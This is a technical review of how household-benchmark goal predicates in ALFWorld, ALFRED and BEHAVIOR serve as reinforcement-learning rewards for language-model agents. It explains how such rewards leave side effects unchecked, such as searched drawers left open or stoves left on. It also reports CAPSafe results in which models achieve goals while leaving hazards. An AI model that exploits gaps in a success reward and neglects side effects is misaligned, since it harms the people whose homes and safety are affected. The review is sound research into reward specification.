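# Household benchmark goal predicates as reinforcement learning rewards for language-model agents

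## ALFWorld and reinforcement learning for language-model agents

ALFWorld is a text-based benchmark of simulated household chores. It counts a chore as done when a logical condition on the simulated room, called the goal predicate, becomes true. Researchers now routinely reuse this condition as the reward for training language-model agents, which are language models that act in an environment by writing actions and reading observations. A goal predicate does not cover most of the room, which raises the question of whether agents trained on it learn to stop once they succeed and to neglect side effects, which are changes they cause that the task did not require and the user would not want.

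### From ALFRED to text games

ALFWorld takes its household tasks from an older benchmark, *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), which sets seven types of task in 120 rendered rooms, thirty each of kitchens, bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms. *ALFRED* specifies the goal of each task in PDDL, a formal language that planning software uses to represent what is true in a world and what each action changes. One goal is that a heated potato rests on a table top. A planner used these goals to produce demonstrations, and crowd workers watched videos of them and described them in English. *ALFRED* trained its own models by imitation and did not use the goal conditions as rewards.

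Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, rebuilt six of the seven task types as text games, leaving out tasks that involve slicing food or using portable containers such as bowls. Each game stores its room as a list of predicates, which are simple statements about objects and places. Their example is a player standing next to a closed microwave with a mug inside:

`at(player, microwave)`, `in(mug, microwave)`, `closed(microwave)`, `openable(microwave)`

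The command to open the microwave replaces `closed(microwave)` with `open(microwave)` in the list of statements about the environment and leaves the rest unchanged. A second component turns the list into English by filling in sentence templates. The goal predicate is a condition on the same list. For "put a hot potato on the countertop", ALFRED's partial scoring checks three conditions: some object has been hot, a potato is on the countertop, and a heated potato is on the countertop. The task is complete when all three hold, whether the microwave door is open or closed.

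The player can go to a piece of furniture, take an object, put it down, open and close things, switch on a lamp, and heat, cool or clean an object at the right appliance. The player can also examine things and check what they are carrying. Recent versions word some commands differently, such as "move" instead of "put". The actions are coarse, so heating a potato takes one command in the text game but a series of movements in the rendered version. A command that fails returns "Nothing happens". The opening text names the furniture but not what is in it, so the player spends a good part of many games searching, often by opening drawers and cabinets.

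| Task type | Example | Training games | Seen test games | Unseen test games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick & Place | put a plate on the coffee table | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in Light | examine a book under the lamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
| Clean & Place | clean the knife and put in the drawer | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat & Place | heat a mug and put on the coffee table | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool & Place | put a cool bottle on the countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
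| Pick Two & Place | put two pencils in the drawer | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

"Seen" games use rooms from training, with the objects moved or changed in number and appearance. "Unseen" games use new rooms with different furniture and layouts. Both sets have the same six task types and the same kinds of goal predicate, so even the unseen games are new only in a fairly narrow way.

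The shortest walkthrough in the ALFWorld paper's appendix takes four commands. The game lists the furniture in a bedroom and gives the task of examining the alarm clock with the desk lamp. The player goes to the desk, takes one of the two alarm clocks there, goes to the side table where the lamp is, and enters `use desklamp 1`. The game replies "You won!" and ends, because the goal for this task type is met when the lamp is on and the player is holding the right object.

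In the code published for *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), each command returns nearly everything a training program needs: a new observation, a score, a flag for whether the game is done, and a list of valid next commands.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving behavior by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes it as a loop in which an agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent uses that observation to choose its next action. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it has observed. The agent also receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how good an action was in a given situation, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the expected total reward.

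For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. Given a task and some recent text, the model assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and training shifts those probabilities. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical current setup. At each turn, the model receives the task, the last two observations and actions, the current observation and the list of valid commands. It writes out some reasoning and then one command, in at most 512 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). An attempt ends at success or after 50 turns. A complete attempt sampled during training is called a rollout. Some prompts also mention when to stop, such as the one in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which includes the instruction to continue until the environment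 reports success.

The return from step $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that step onward, with later rewards scaled down:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. In Murphy's example with $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that reaches a reward of 1 in 15 steps gets a discounted return of $0.99^{15} = 0.86$, and one that takes 17 steps gets $0.99^{17} = 0.84$. A discount factor below 1 therefore favors faster attempts, while with $\gamma = 1$ both attempts would get the same return.

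The simplest way to turn a household game into a learning problem is to use a success reward, which is given once, when the goal predicate becomes true. All other rewards are zero, so the return has at most one nonzero term. If the success reward is 1 and success comes at step $T$, the return from step $t$ is $\gamma^{T-t}$. With $\gamma = 1$, the return is 1 at every step of a winning rollout and 0 at every step of a losing one, regardless of what happened along the way.

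A return is hard to interpret on its own. Winning a game that the model nearly always wins provides far less information about which actions to encourage than winning one it usually loses. Training methods therefore use the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout or an action scored than the others it is compared with. They make actions with positive advantage more likely and actions with negative advantage less likely.

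### The group-relative advantage

Older methods estimate the advantage with the help of a second neural network, often about as large as the policy, which learns to predict returns. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training language models to solve mathematics problems, introduced a cheaper way called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the average reward of that group serves as the standard of comparison. For a group of $G$ attempts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

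$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

the reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and a fraction $p$ of the group succeeds, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Each success then has advantage $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure has advantage $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. For example, if two of eight attempts at the same ALFWorld game succeed, each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If six succeed, the advantages are about +0.58 and −1.73. If all eight succeed or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so no attempt can be favored over another. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant of GRPO that discards any group in which all attempts succeed or all fail.

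For each token in a rollout, the training program computes the ratio of the token's probability under the current model to its probability under the version that generated it. It then adjusts the parameters to raise that ratio where the advantage is positive and lower it where the advantage is negative. In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. A clipping rule ensures that pushing the ratio beyond a narrow band around 1 brings no further gain in the training objective, and a separate penalty discourages drift from a reference model, usually the one training started from.

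That last feature matters a lot in a game with many steps. Zhang and colleagues show a complete training rollout for the task "put two toiletpaper in drawer". The agent puts one roll in the drawer at step 5, takes it out at step 6 and puts it back at step 7. It then visits the sink for no evident reason before fetching the second roll. The reward is 0 for the first eleven steps and 10 at step 12, when the second roll goes in and the game ends. Basic GRPO would give all twelve actions the same advantage, including the useless ones. If useless actions appear about as often in failures as in successes, their effects tend to cancel over many rollouts, but this is a slow way to learn which actions mattered.

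Much recent research on ALFWorld is aimed at assigning credit more finely. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) keep the comparison between whole rollouts and add one between actions taken from the same state. Rollouts of the same game start identically and often pass through the same states, so these comparisons need no extra rollouts. With the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they report 14.8% success on ALFWorld from prompting alone, 77.6% after GRPO and 90.8% with their method. By October 2026, Zhang and colleagues had reached 96.3% with the same model, using another refinement.

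Their training uses 250 updates, each with eight rollouts on each of 16 tasks, for a total of 32,000 attempts. In their ALFWorld runs with a smaller model of the same family, the success rate during training rose from 60.3% (updates 26 to 50) to 95.3% (the last 25 updates), while the average attempt shrank from 29.3 steps to 10.2. Attempts got shorter partly because far fewer of them failed, and failed attempts can run to the 50-step limit.

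When ALFWorld was new, Shridhar and colleagues first tried to train their text agent with a reward for completing the goal, but it made no meaningful progress. The agent had to write its commands one token at a time, and they estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid ten-token command at about $7 \times 10^{-44}$. Because the agent practically never received a reward, they had it imitate a rule-based expert instead. A modern language model writes sensible commands before any training on the game, and many setups also give it a list of valid commands. Even a success rate of 14.8% is enough for some groups of eight attempts to include a success.

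### Score, filter and reward

Researchers put the goal predicate check to three different uses, and it affects the agent very differently in each.

The oldest use is reporting a score. *From Trajectories to Prefixes* (2026), for example, gives ALFWorld results by task type, where succeeding means reaching the required final state. If the goal predicate omits something that matters, the score will be too generous, but the agent's behavior stays as it was. (Researchers do choose between methods by their scores, so a little influence leaks back that way.)

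The check can also filter demonstrations. In one stage, *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models* (2026) replayed ALFWorld's hand-coded expert plans in the game and kept only the winning ones as examples for a model to imitate. The check determines which games enter the training data, but the model learns to copy everything the expert does in them. In another walkthrough from the ALFWorld appendix, the player is looking for a cloth, opens a drawer, finds only a candle and closes the drawer before moving on. A model that imitates this game practices closing drawers, although the goal, a clean cloth in the bathtub, doesn't require it.

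When the check supplies the reward, the model learns from its own attempts, and the check determines which of them training reinforces. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, uses GRPO on ALFWorld in groups of eight, with a reward for task success at the end and a discount factor of 1. Of the three uses of the check, only this one shapes behavior through trial and error. Repeatedly filtering a model's own attempts and retraining it on the successful ones is in effect training with a success reward, but filtering a fixed set of expert demonstrations is very different. Under a pure success reward, the model has no expert whose habits it could pick up, and it can find ways to succeed that nobody demonstrated. Closing a drawer affects its reward only if that changes whether the goal predicate becomes true or, with discounting, how soon.

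## What a household goal predicate leaves unchecked

The goal predicate for a household chore is usually short. For "put a hot mug in the cabinet", it amounts to one line of logic:

$$\exists o\,\exists r\;\big(\text{mug}(o) \wedge \text{cabinet}(r) \wedge \text{isHot}(o) \wedge \text{in}(o,r)\big)$$

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is some" and $\wedge$ means "and". The formula is true when some object $o$ is a mug, some receptacle $r$ (anything that can hold objects, such as a shelf, a drawer or a sink) is a cabinet, and the mug is hot and in the cabinet. It has the same form as the success rule Shridhar and colleagues give for an ALFRED task, putting a hot potato slice on the counter. The agent succeeds at that task if any heated potato slice is on any counter top when the attempt ends.

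The goal predicate accepts any mug and any cabinet, so an agent in a kitchen with three mugs can heat whichever one it finds first, even if the user meant a particular one. Goals about particular objects are harder to plan for. *Understanding Natural Language in Context* (2022), which translates English instructions into plans for ALFRED tasks, leaves such goals to future work, giving the example of warming a green cup instead of any cup.

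### Required, forbidden and unscored variables

The goal predicate covers very little of the state that the simulator tracks. An unscored variable is a part of that state that the predicate does not mention. In the mug task, most of the room's state is unscored.

| Status | Parts of the state |
|---|---|
| Required | One mug is hot, and the same mug is in a cabinet |
| Forbidden | Nothing |
| Unscored | Whether each cabinet, drawer, fridge and microwave is open; where the plates, food and other objects are; which lamps are on; whether the mug is clean; where the agent is standing |

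The formula forbids nothing because none of its clauses requires a fact to be false. An agent can fail by doing too little, undoing one of the two required facts or running out of turns, but not by leaving the fridge open or putting the plates in odd places. The other mugs are a borderline case because any of them could satisfy the formula, but once one mug does, the rest make no difference.

In a sample game from Shridhar and colleagues, who built ALFWorld, the agent must put two remote controls in an armchair. The living room also has 21 drawers and one cabinet, which can be open or closed in $2^{22}$ (4,194,304) combinations. Once both remote controls are in the armchair, the task counts as done regardless of which drawers are open or whether the cabinet is.

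### Whether the doors have to be closed

A stricter goal predicate could include a clause requiring every receptacle to be closed:

$$\forall r\; \neg\,\text{opened}(r)$$

Here $\forall$ means "for every" and $\neg$ means "not". Such a clause would be easy to write because the ALFRED planning domain reproduced in *SCOPE* (2026) already includes the predicate `opened`, along with `isHot` and `isOn`.

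Shridhar and colleagues list four success conditions for the hot potato slice task: the potato is sliced, a slice is hot, a slice is on a counter top, and the hot slice is the one on the counter top. None of them covers the microwave door or the knife. The three conditions for ALFWorld's unsliced potato don't cover doors either.

In ALFRED's demonstrations, however, the robot does close things. In one, it puts two pencils away and then closes the cabinet, according to a crowd worker who watched the video. In another, it chills a slice of lettuce by putting it in the fridge, shutting the door and opening it again several seconds later.

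One explanation is that the planner behind the demonstrations had a stricter goal than the evaluation did. *AsgardBench* (Tupini, Liden and colleagues, 2026) gives some indirect support for this. It uses the same simulator as ALFRED, AI2-THOR, and its kitchen tasks count as complete only if the agent leaves the room in a reasonable state, with the fridge closed and the faucet off. The paper says this mirrors cleanup constraints in earlier work, and cites ALFRED.

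The other explanation is that closing doors was part of the planner's rules for acting. *What Should I Do Now?* (2019), which shares authors Daniel Gordon and Dieter Fox with the ALFRED paper, describes an earlier household planning domain in which the agent may open a receptacle only when all receptacles are closed. A planner following this rule must close one drawer before opening the next, whatever its goal. The ALFRED paper describes its planning goals only by example, so either explanation is possible.

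The check that matters for reinforcement learning is the one in the text game, and it evidently does not require closed doors. In the training rollout that Zhang and colleagues printed, the game ended in success when the second roll of toilet paper went into the drawer. According to the game rules in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, a drawer must be open before anything can go into it. The drawer was therefore open when the goal predicate became true, which a closed-door clause would have ruled out. This is one game of one task type, but it is hard to see why the check would be stricter for the others. The mug task would also end with the cabinet open, because cabinets follow the same rule as drawers.

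Closing a drawer also has no practical use during an ALFWorld game. *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* (2023) lists the true preconditions of the game's actions, and opening a receptacle requires only that it is visible to the agent and not already open. An agent can search 21 drawers and leave them all open without hindering its later actions.

### What the goal omits and what the simulator omits

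The simulator records whether a drawer is open, but the goal predicate does not check it. The simulator does not model some other things that could go wrong in a real kitchen.

In ALFWorld's text game, a single command heats a mug. The agent doesn't have to open the microwave, and the state doesn't record whether the microwave is running. An agent could open the door for some other reason and leave it open, but it can't leave the microwave on. Washing also takes one command and involves no faucet. In ALFRED's rendered rooms, by contrast, the agent has separate actions for switching things on and off, and crowd workers describe the robot turning the water on and then off again.

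| What could go wrong | ALFWorld text game | ALFRED rendered rooms |
|---|---|---|
| A searched drawer stays open | Simulated but unscored | Simulated but unscored |
| An unrelated object ends up somewhere else | Simulated but unscored | Simulated but unscored |
| The microwave stays on after heating | Not simulated | Simulated but unscored |
| The faucet keeps running | Not simulated | Simulated but unscored |

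The rendered rooms are also incomplete. Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues (2026) point out in *CAPSafe*, a household safety benchmark, that AI2-THOR has trouble representing whether something is wet or past its expiry date. ALFWorld has no spills or fires.

The two kinds of omission need different repairs. If the simulator tracks a variable, such as whether a drawer is open, a researcher can count the open drawers in a recorded game and add a clause to the goal. If the simulator doesn't track the variable, someone has to build new states and actions first. An agent in ALFWorld can also get a lot of practice at leaving drawers open, but it can't practice either switching off a microwave or leaving it on. If training in ALFWorld made an agent careless with real appliances, the carelessness would have to carry over from other behavior it learned there.

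Some changes also cannot be reversed. Shridhar and colleagues mention an ALFRED agent that has to clean an apple and put it in the fridge, but makes the task impossible by slicing the only apple in the room. Slicing the apple prevents the agent from earning the reward only because the task is about an apple. If the agent sliced a tomato along the way, it would still get the full reward as long as it finished the task. *Understanding Natural Language in Context* raises the same concern and proposes more conservative goals, such as putting a *whole* tomato on the table. ALFWorld avoids the problem by leaving out slicing, so most of the mess an agent can make there is reversible.

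### Side effects, frame conditions and hazards

Not every change in an unscored variable is a side effect, because the user may not mind it. Two related terms help to sort the cases. A frame condition is the requirement that whatever the task does not concern stays as it was. If $s_0$ is the state at the start and $s_T$ the state at the end, it can be written as

$$v(s_T) = v(s_0) \quad \text{for every variable } v \text{ that the task does not concern.}$$

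A hazard is a situation that could injure someone or damage something, whether or not the agent brought it about.

ALFWorld applies something like a frame condition to single actions. Opening the microwave, for example, changes only the door. The goal predicate doesn't restrict what else changes over the whole task, so an agent can earn the reward through a long series of well-defined actions and still leave the room in disarray.

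Once someone has decided which variables the task concerns, a program can check a frame condition by comparing two states. Finding side effects also requires judging what the user wants. In easy cases the two checks give the same result, but in a household they fairly soon differ.

An agent looking for a cloth has to open a drawer to search it, so a frame condition that had to hold at every step would make the search impossible. By the end of the task, the drawer no longer needs to be open. Leaving it open violates the frame condition, and is also a minor side effect if the user minds. In the ALFWorld walkthrough with the cloth, the player avoids this by closing the drawer right after looking inside, which takes one command.

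The task "examine the alarm clock with the desk lamp" requires the lamp to be on, so a lit lamp is neither a side effect nor a violation of the frame condition. The same is true of the alarm clock, which the player has taken from the desk and is still holding at the end. An agent that always restored everything before finishing would switch the lamp off, put the clock back, and fail the task.

Objects that are in the way are harder to judge. In an example from Tupini and colleagues, an agent trying to wash a mug finds a wine bottle and a potato in the sink. It sets the mug down, moves the bottle to the counter and picks up the potato to move it too. Leaving the bottle on the counter violates a strict frame condition that covers it, but most people would not want it back in the sink. If the agent had moved a vase off a shelf to make room for something, they probably would want the vase put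 back. Comparing the start and end states shows a moved object in both cases, so distinguishing them requires knowing what people want from their kitchens and shelves.

A fourth case comes from BEHAVIOR, a large set of simulated household activities from Stanford. In *cool_cakes-0*, a hot fruitcake starts inside an oven that is switched on. The goal is for the cake to be on a cookie sheet and no longer hot, and it does not include the state of the oven. An agent that takes the cake out and leaves the oven on has caused no side effect and has respected the frame condition, since the oven was already on. But it has left a hazard, and nearly any user would have wanted it to turn the oven off, even though a strict frame condition would count that as a violation.

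### Goals in BEHAVIOR

Stanford's *The BEHAVIOR Dataset of Activity Definitions and BDDL* describes each activity as a list of objects, an initial condition and a goal condition, all written in a logical language similar to ALFRED's. Unlike PDDL, the language has no symbols for actions, so an activity definition cannot serve as a planning problem by itself. An activity ends when the goal predicate becomes true or time runs out, according to Stanford's simulator documentation.

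These goals are somewhat richer than the mug formula. The cake activity requires something to be false, namely that the cake is hot, so it has a forbidden variable. Others use "for every" where ALFRED uses "some". In Stanford's *cook_hot_dogs-0*, two uncooked hot dogs start in the fridge of a kitchen with a microwave, and the goal is

$$\forall h\;\big(\text{hotdog}(h) \rightarrow \text{cooked}(h)\big),$$

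which means that every hot dog is cooked. The agent can't stop after the first one. It can, however, leave the fridge open, since neither the fridge nor the microwave appears in the goal.

One BEHAVIOR activity, "preserving food", does require something to be closed. *Embodied Agent Interface*, a benchmark that includes BEHAVIOR activities, gives its full goal. The instruction is to slice and cook the strawberries, seal them in a jar and freeze the beef. The goal requires every strawberry to be sliced, cooked and inside the jar, the jar to be closed, and the beef to be frozen and in the fridge. The designers evidently could write a clause about a lid, and they did so here because the instruction says to seal the jar. They wrote no clause about the fridge door, although the same instruction depends on the fridge staying cold.

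### Success and safety in CAPSafe

None of this shows how often an agent that reaches its goal leaves something wrong. CAPSafe, from Toshiba's Cambridge laboratory, gives the most direct figures, although it measures hazards rather than side effects.

Farag and colleagues took their rooms from TEACH, a dataset built on ALFRED's scenes, and gave models 243 tasks covering 18 kinds of chores, such as boiling a potato, making breakfast or wiping the stove burners. The average room has 96 objects and 12 potential hazards, of which about five can arise during the work and seven after it. In one task, the model must microwave a plate with a slice of potato on it, but there is a metal spoon inside the microwave, one of the plates is dirty, and one of the potatoes has expired. Afterward, the model should leave the cabinet, fridge and microwave closed, and the microwave, stove and sink off. Every task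 has at least one safe solution.

The model receives a complete description of the room, including the properties that make something hazardous, and writes its whole plan at once. A text simulator inspired by ALFWorld carries out the plan and judges success by comparing the final state with the goal. A separate safety checker examines each action before it happens and inspects the room at the end. Because the model writes the whole plan in advance, it can add tidying actions after the step that achieves the goal.

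The table shows the results for all nine models. The first two columns of figures give results with a basic prompt, which has two example plans from rooms without hazards and no safety advice. The last column gives each model's best rate of safe success under any of five prompts.

| Model | Success, basic prompt | Safe success, basic prompt | Best safe success, any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro | 93.42% | 35.80% | 78.19% |
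| GPT-5-mini | 83.13% | 25.10% | 53.09% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 82.30% | 25.93% | 63.79% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.43% | 16.46% | 44.86% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 60.49% | 16.05% | 39.51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.56% | 15.64% | 31.28% |
| Llama3.3-70B | 41.98% | 11.93% | 29.22% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.04% | 11.93% | 19.75% |
| Mistral-7B | 21.40% | 10.70% | 15.64% |

Gemini-3-pro achieved the goal in 227 of the 243 tasks with the basic prompt, but only 87 of those plans were free of hazards. A reward based on the goal check would have been the same for the other 140 as for these 87. The gap shows how much a goal check can miss in rooms full of hazards, but it doesn't show whether a success reward makes agents less careful, because Farag and colleagues did not train any of the models.

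Better prompts narrowed the gap between success and safe success, but safe success remained lower for every model under every prompt. Gemini-3-pro had the highest success rate, 93.83%, when the example plans showed how to deal with hazards, but its safe success rate was 58.02%. Adding safety guidelines to the prompt raised safe success to 76.13% and left success unchanged. When the model also reviewed and revised its plan before the simulator ran it, safe success reached 78.19%, the highest rate recorded, but success fell to 90.12%. The same step lowered GPT-5-mini's success rate from 79.84% to 60.91%.

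The safety standard is strict, which makes the basic-prompt figures look more alarming than they are. A single hazard of any severity makes a plan unsafe, so an open drawer, cabinet or fridge counts the same as a stove left on. Yet the benchmark rates the open doors as low in severity, a microwave left on as high and a stove left on as severe. (The ratings average the scores of two language models. The majority vote of three human judges matched the ranking on 93.3% of 30 hazard pairs.) Much of what the checker counts is also not a side effect of the agent's actions. For example, serving food on a plate that was dirty from the start is unhygienic, but the agent did not make the plate dirty.

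The models often identified hazards when asked directly. In a separate test of 1,000 single actions, half safe and half unsafe, Qwen3-32B classified 92.6% correctly. Yet even with the most helpful prompt, only about half of its full plans avoided all hazards. It seems to have more trouble accounting for hazards throughout a long plan than identifying them.

Among unsafe runs in which the models had reviewed their own plans, an average of 67% had hazards only during the work, 19% only after it, and 14% both. For Gemini-3-pro, however, hazards left at the end accounted for 62% of unsafe runs. It had become fairly good at avoiding metal spoons and spoiled potatoes, and its remaining failures were mostly things like open doors and appliances that were still on.

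## How training runs turn task success into reward

ALFWorld reports after every command whether the goal predicate is true, so turning the evaluation check into a reward takes little work. Researchers often describe the result as a binary reward, 1 for success and 0 for failure, but several have added penalties, bonuses or a judge's ratings. Any of these additions could in principle make the reward depend on a variable the goal predicate doesn't check, such as whether a drawer is open.

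### From copied successes to rewards

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) used an early method that stayed close to imitation. They trained GPT-2 medium, a 345-million-parameter language model, to imitate 42 of ALFWorld's 3,553 expert demonstrations. The model then played more games on its own, and they trained it to imitate its successful attempts. The reward was 1 for completing the goal and 0 otherwise, and the model learned nothing from failed attempts. The success rate rose from 47% to 69% in seen rooms and from 40% to 60% in unseen ones.

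In one published test game, the trained agent has to rinse an egg and put it in the microwave. It cleans the egg, opens the microwave and puts the egg in, and the game ends with the door still open. A similar attempt during training would have become another example to imitate.

Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded intermediate steps too. Their agent sees a picture of the room along with a text description, and its reward at each step is

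$$r_t = 50\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached}] + \mathbf{1}[\text{subgoal reached}] - \mathbf{1}[\text{action inadmissible}],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. An action is inadmissible if the game does not allow it in the current state.

Many later papers use the same reward as Feng and colleagues did for Group-in-Group Policy Optimization, or GiGPO, their method of comparing actions taken from the same state. They explain the method with rewards of 1 and 0, but in their ALFWorld runs they gave 10 for success and 0 for failure, subtracted 0.1 for each invalid action, and set a limit of 50 steps. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), which studies how well trained agents cope with new domains, uses their published training code and the same numbers. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (2026), which introduces GraphGPO, a graph-based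 way of assigning credit, also uses the same reward.

In *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, Fei, Ji and colleagues (2025) deliberately use a simple reward of 1 if the new state meets the goal conditions and 0 otherwise, with nothing for format or length. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) also define success as 1 and failure as 0, but they make the reward easier to reach by starting the agent near the end of a known solution and moving the starting point earlier as the agent improves.

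In *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, the agent trains inside another model's simulation of the game. Because there is no real simulator state to check, a program compares the record of the attempt with the goal. The program also gives partial credit and subtracts points for idleness and repetition. Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, use Feng and colleagues' setup but add a separate judge model that rates every step.

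| Method | Reward on ALFWorld | Could an added term depend on an unscored variable? |
|---|---|---|
| Micheli and Fleuret, 2021 | 1 for success, 0 otherwise; the model imitates its successes | No added term |
| Zhai and colleagues, 2024 | 50 for the goal, 1 for a subgoal, −1 for an inadmissible action | Probably not |
| Feng and colleagues, 2025, and later papers with the same reward | 10 for success, 0 for failure, −0.1 for an invalid action; 50-step limit | No |
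| Fei and colleagues, 2025 | 1 for success, 0 otherwise; 30-step limit | No added term |
| *Masked Diffusion Language Models*, 2026 | 1 for the goal; partial credit of 0.03, 0.25 or 0.35; −0.05 for an idle attempt; repetition penalties | Perhaps, through the repetition penalties |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | 1 for success, 0 otherwise; 50-step limit | No added term |
| Fan and colleagues, 2026 | Success or failure, −0.1 for an invalid action, plus a judge's rating of each step | Yes, through the judge's idea of progress |

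### What the added terms do

The penalty of 0.1 is small next to a success reward of 10, but the group-relative advantage can magnify it. Suppose all eight attempts at a game succeed, and one includes a single invalid action. Feng and colleagues define an attempt's reward as the sum of its step rewards, so seven attempts score 10 and one scores 9.9. The mean is 9.9875 and the standard deviation is about 0.033. The attempt with the invalid action gets an advantage of about −2.65, and the others get about +0.38 each. A group with seven clean successes and one outright failure would produce the same advantages.

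A binary reward would have given all eight attempts an advantage of zero. The exact figures depend on how the code assigns the penalty to steps. Feng and colleagues also tested a version of GiGPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which keeps the penalty small. Dividing by it, though, makes minor reward terms matter more as agents improve. At a success rate of 96%, about 72% of groups of eight would consist entirely of successes if every game were equally hard, and in those groups only the penalty distinguishes one attempt from another. The division would also magnify a small penalty for open drawers, but none of these rewards includes one.

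The invalid-action penalty does not fill that gap, because it penalizes an agent neither for leaving a drawer open nor for closing it. Zhai and colleagues, for example, print a prompt in which cabinet 1 is open and "close cabinet 1" is listed as an admissible action.

The penalty may not be needed to reduce invalid actions. In ScienceWorld, a text game about simple science experiments, Fei and colleagues found that invalid actions nearly disappeared after 50 training updates with only the success reward. The average length of an attempt also fell from about 20 steps to 12.5.

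Subgoal bonuses and partial credit reward progress toward the same goal, so they are unlikely to depend on the state of the rest of the room. They mainly help weak models. The smallest agent in *Masked Diffusion Language Models*, with 1.2 billion parameters, succeeded in only 5.7% of ALFWorld games before training. At that rate, eight attempts at a game would all fail about 63% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them with a binary reward, whereas partial credit can distinguish between failed attempts. The repetition penalties could conceivably affect tidying, if going back to a drawer to close it counts as a repeat.

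The judge's ratings are the clearest exception. Fan and colleagues use a decision model, which answers yes/no questions with probabilities, and ask it whether each step made progress toward completing the task. If $p_{i,k}$ is its answer for step $k$ of attempt $i$, the advantage becomes

$$A_{i,k} = A^{\text{RL}}_{i,k} + w\,\frac{p_{i,k}-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,0.1)}.$$

Here $A^{\text{RL}}_{i,k}$ is the advantage from the underlying training method, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratings over all steps in the group. The weight $w$ is 1 in the main ALFWorld runs. A step with a below-average rating loses credit, even in a successful attempt.

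The judge is told to count a useful new move as progress, but not repeats, steps without effect, unexplained returns to places already searched, or steps involving an object the task doesn't need. An agent trained this way might leave unrelated objects alone more often, which would prevent some side effects. But closing a searched drawer doesn't help get a mug to the cabinet, so the judge would probably rate that step low and training would make it rarer.

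### Success rates then and now

Du and colleagues compare several methods on Qwen2.5 models of two sizes. PPO is one of the older methods that need a second network.

| Training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompting only | 4.1% | 14.8% |
| PPO | 54.4% | 80.4% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 90.8% |
| Du and colleagues' method | 90.1% | 96.1% |

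The 2024 agent of Zhai and colleagues also had about seven billion parameters, but it succeeded in only 21.7% of games, up from 17.7% before reinforcement learning. It worked from pictures and trained for only 5,000 environment steps, whereas Feng and colleagues trained for 150 updates of 128 attempts each, or 19,200 attempts of up to 50 steps.

The ranking in the table is probably right, but the exact gaps are less certain. Du and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. When Fan and colleagues retrained the smaller model, GiGPO scored almost the same, at 86.3%, but GRPO reached only 66.3%. The environment also varies. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* reports incomplete observations and other problems in the default version of ALFWorld, and reran GRPO and GiGPO in an improved one.

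In 2025, Fei and colleagues had already reached 99.29% in seen rooms and 96.27% in unseen ones with a model of the same size, so the 96.1% from November 2026 isn't a record either. However, their prompts suited the model better, and it already succeeded in 31% of games before training. Recent progress is easier to see in smaller models. Fan and colleagues got the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 94.0% in seen rooms and 93.6% in unseen ones by adding their judge to GraphGPO.

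Imitation can also produce high scores. In 2021, Micheli and Fleuret trained GPT-2 medium on all 3,553 demonstrations, and it succeeded in 91% of seen games and 95% of unseen ones. Fei and colleagues suggest that relying on human-annotated data puts a ceiling on performance, because three methods that used it scored around 80% in their tests. The 2021 result makes such a ceiling doubtful, at least in ALFWorld. A success reward has the more certain advantage of working without thousands of demonstrations.

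### What the papers measure

Success rates are the main result in all of these papers, usually broken down by task type. Many also report how efficiently the agent learns or acts. Feng and colleagues track how often attempts pass through the same state and how much computing time their method adds. Du and colleagues count the different situations the agent reaches and the environment steps training uses. *Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports the share of groups in which every attempt earned the same reward, which was 34.6% with its better simulator and 47.3% with the other.

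Fan and colleagues classify the agent's steps and find that GRPO and GiGPO agents return to places they have visited far more often than they go to new ones, while agents trained with the judge do the opposite. They treat looking around, checking the inventory and examining things as idle because these actions do nothing for the task. Idle actions fell from 23% of steps to 3% with the judge.

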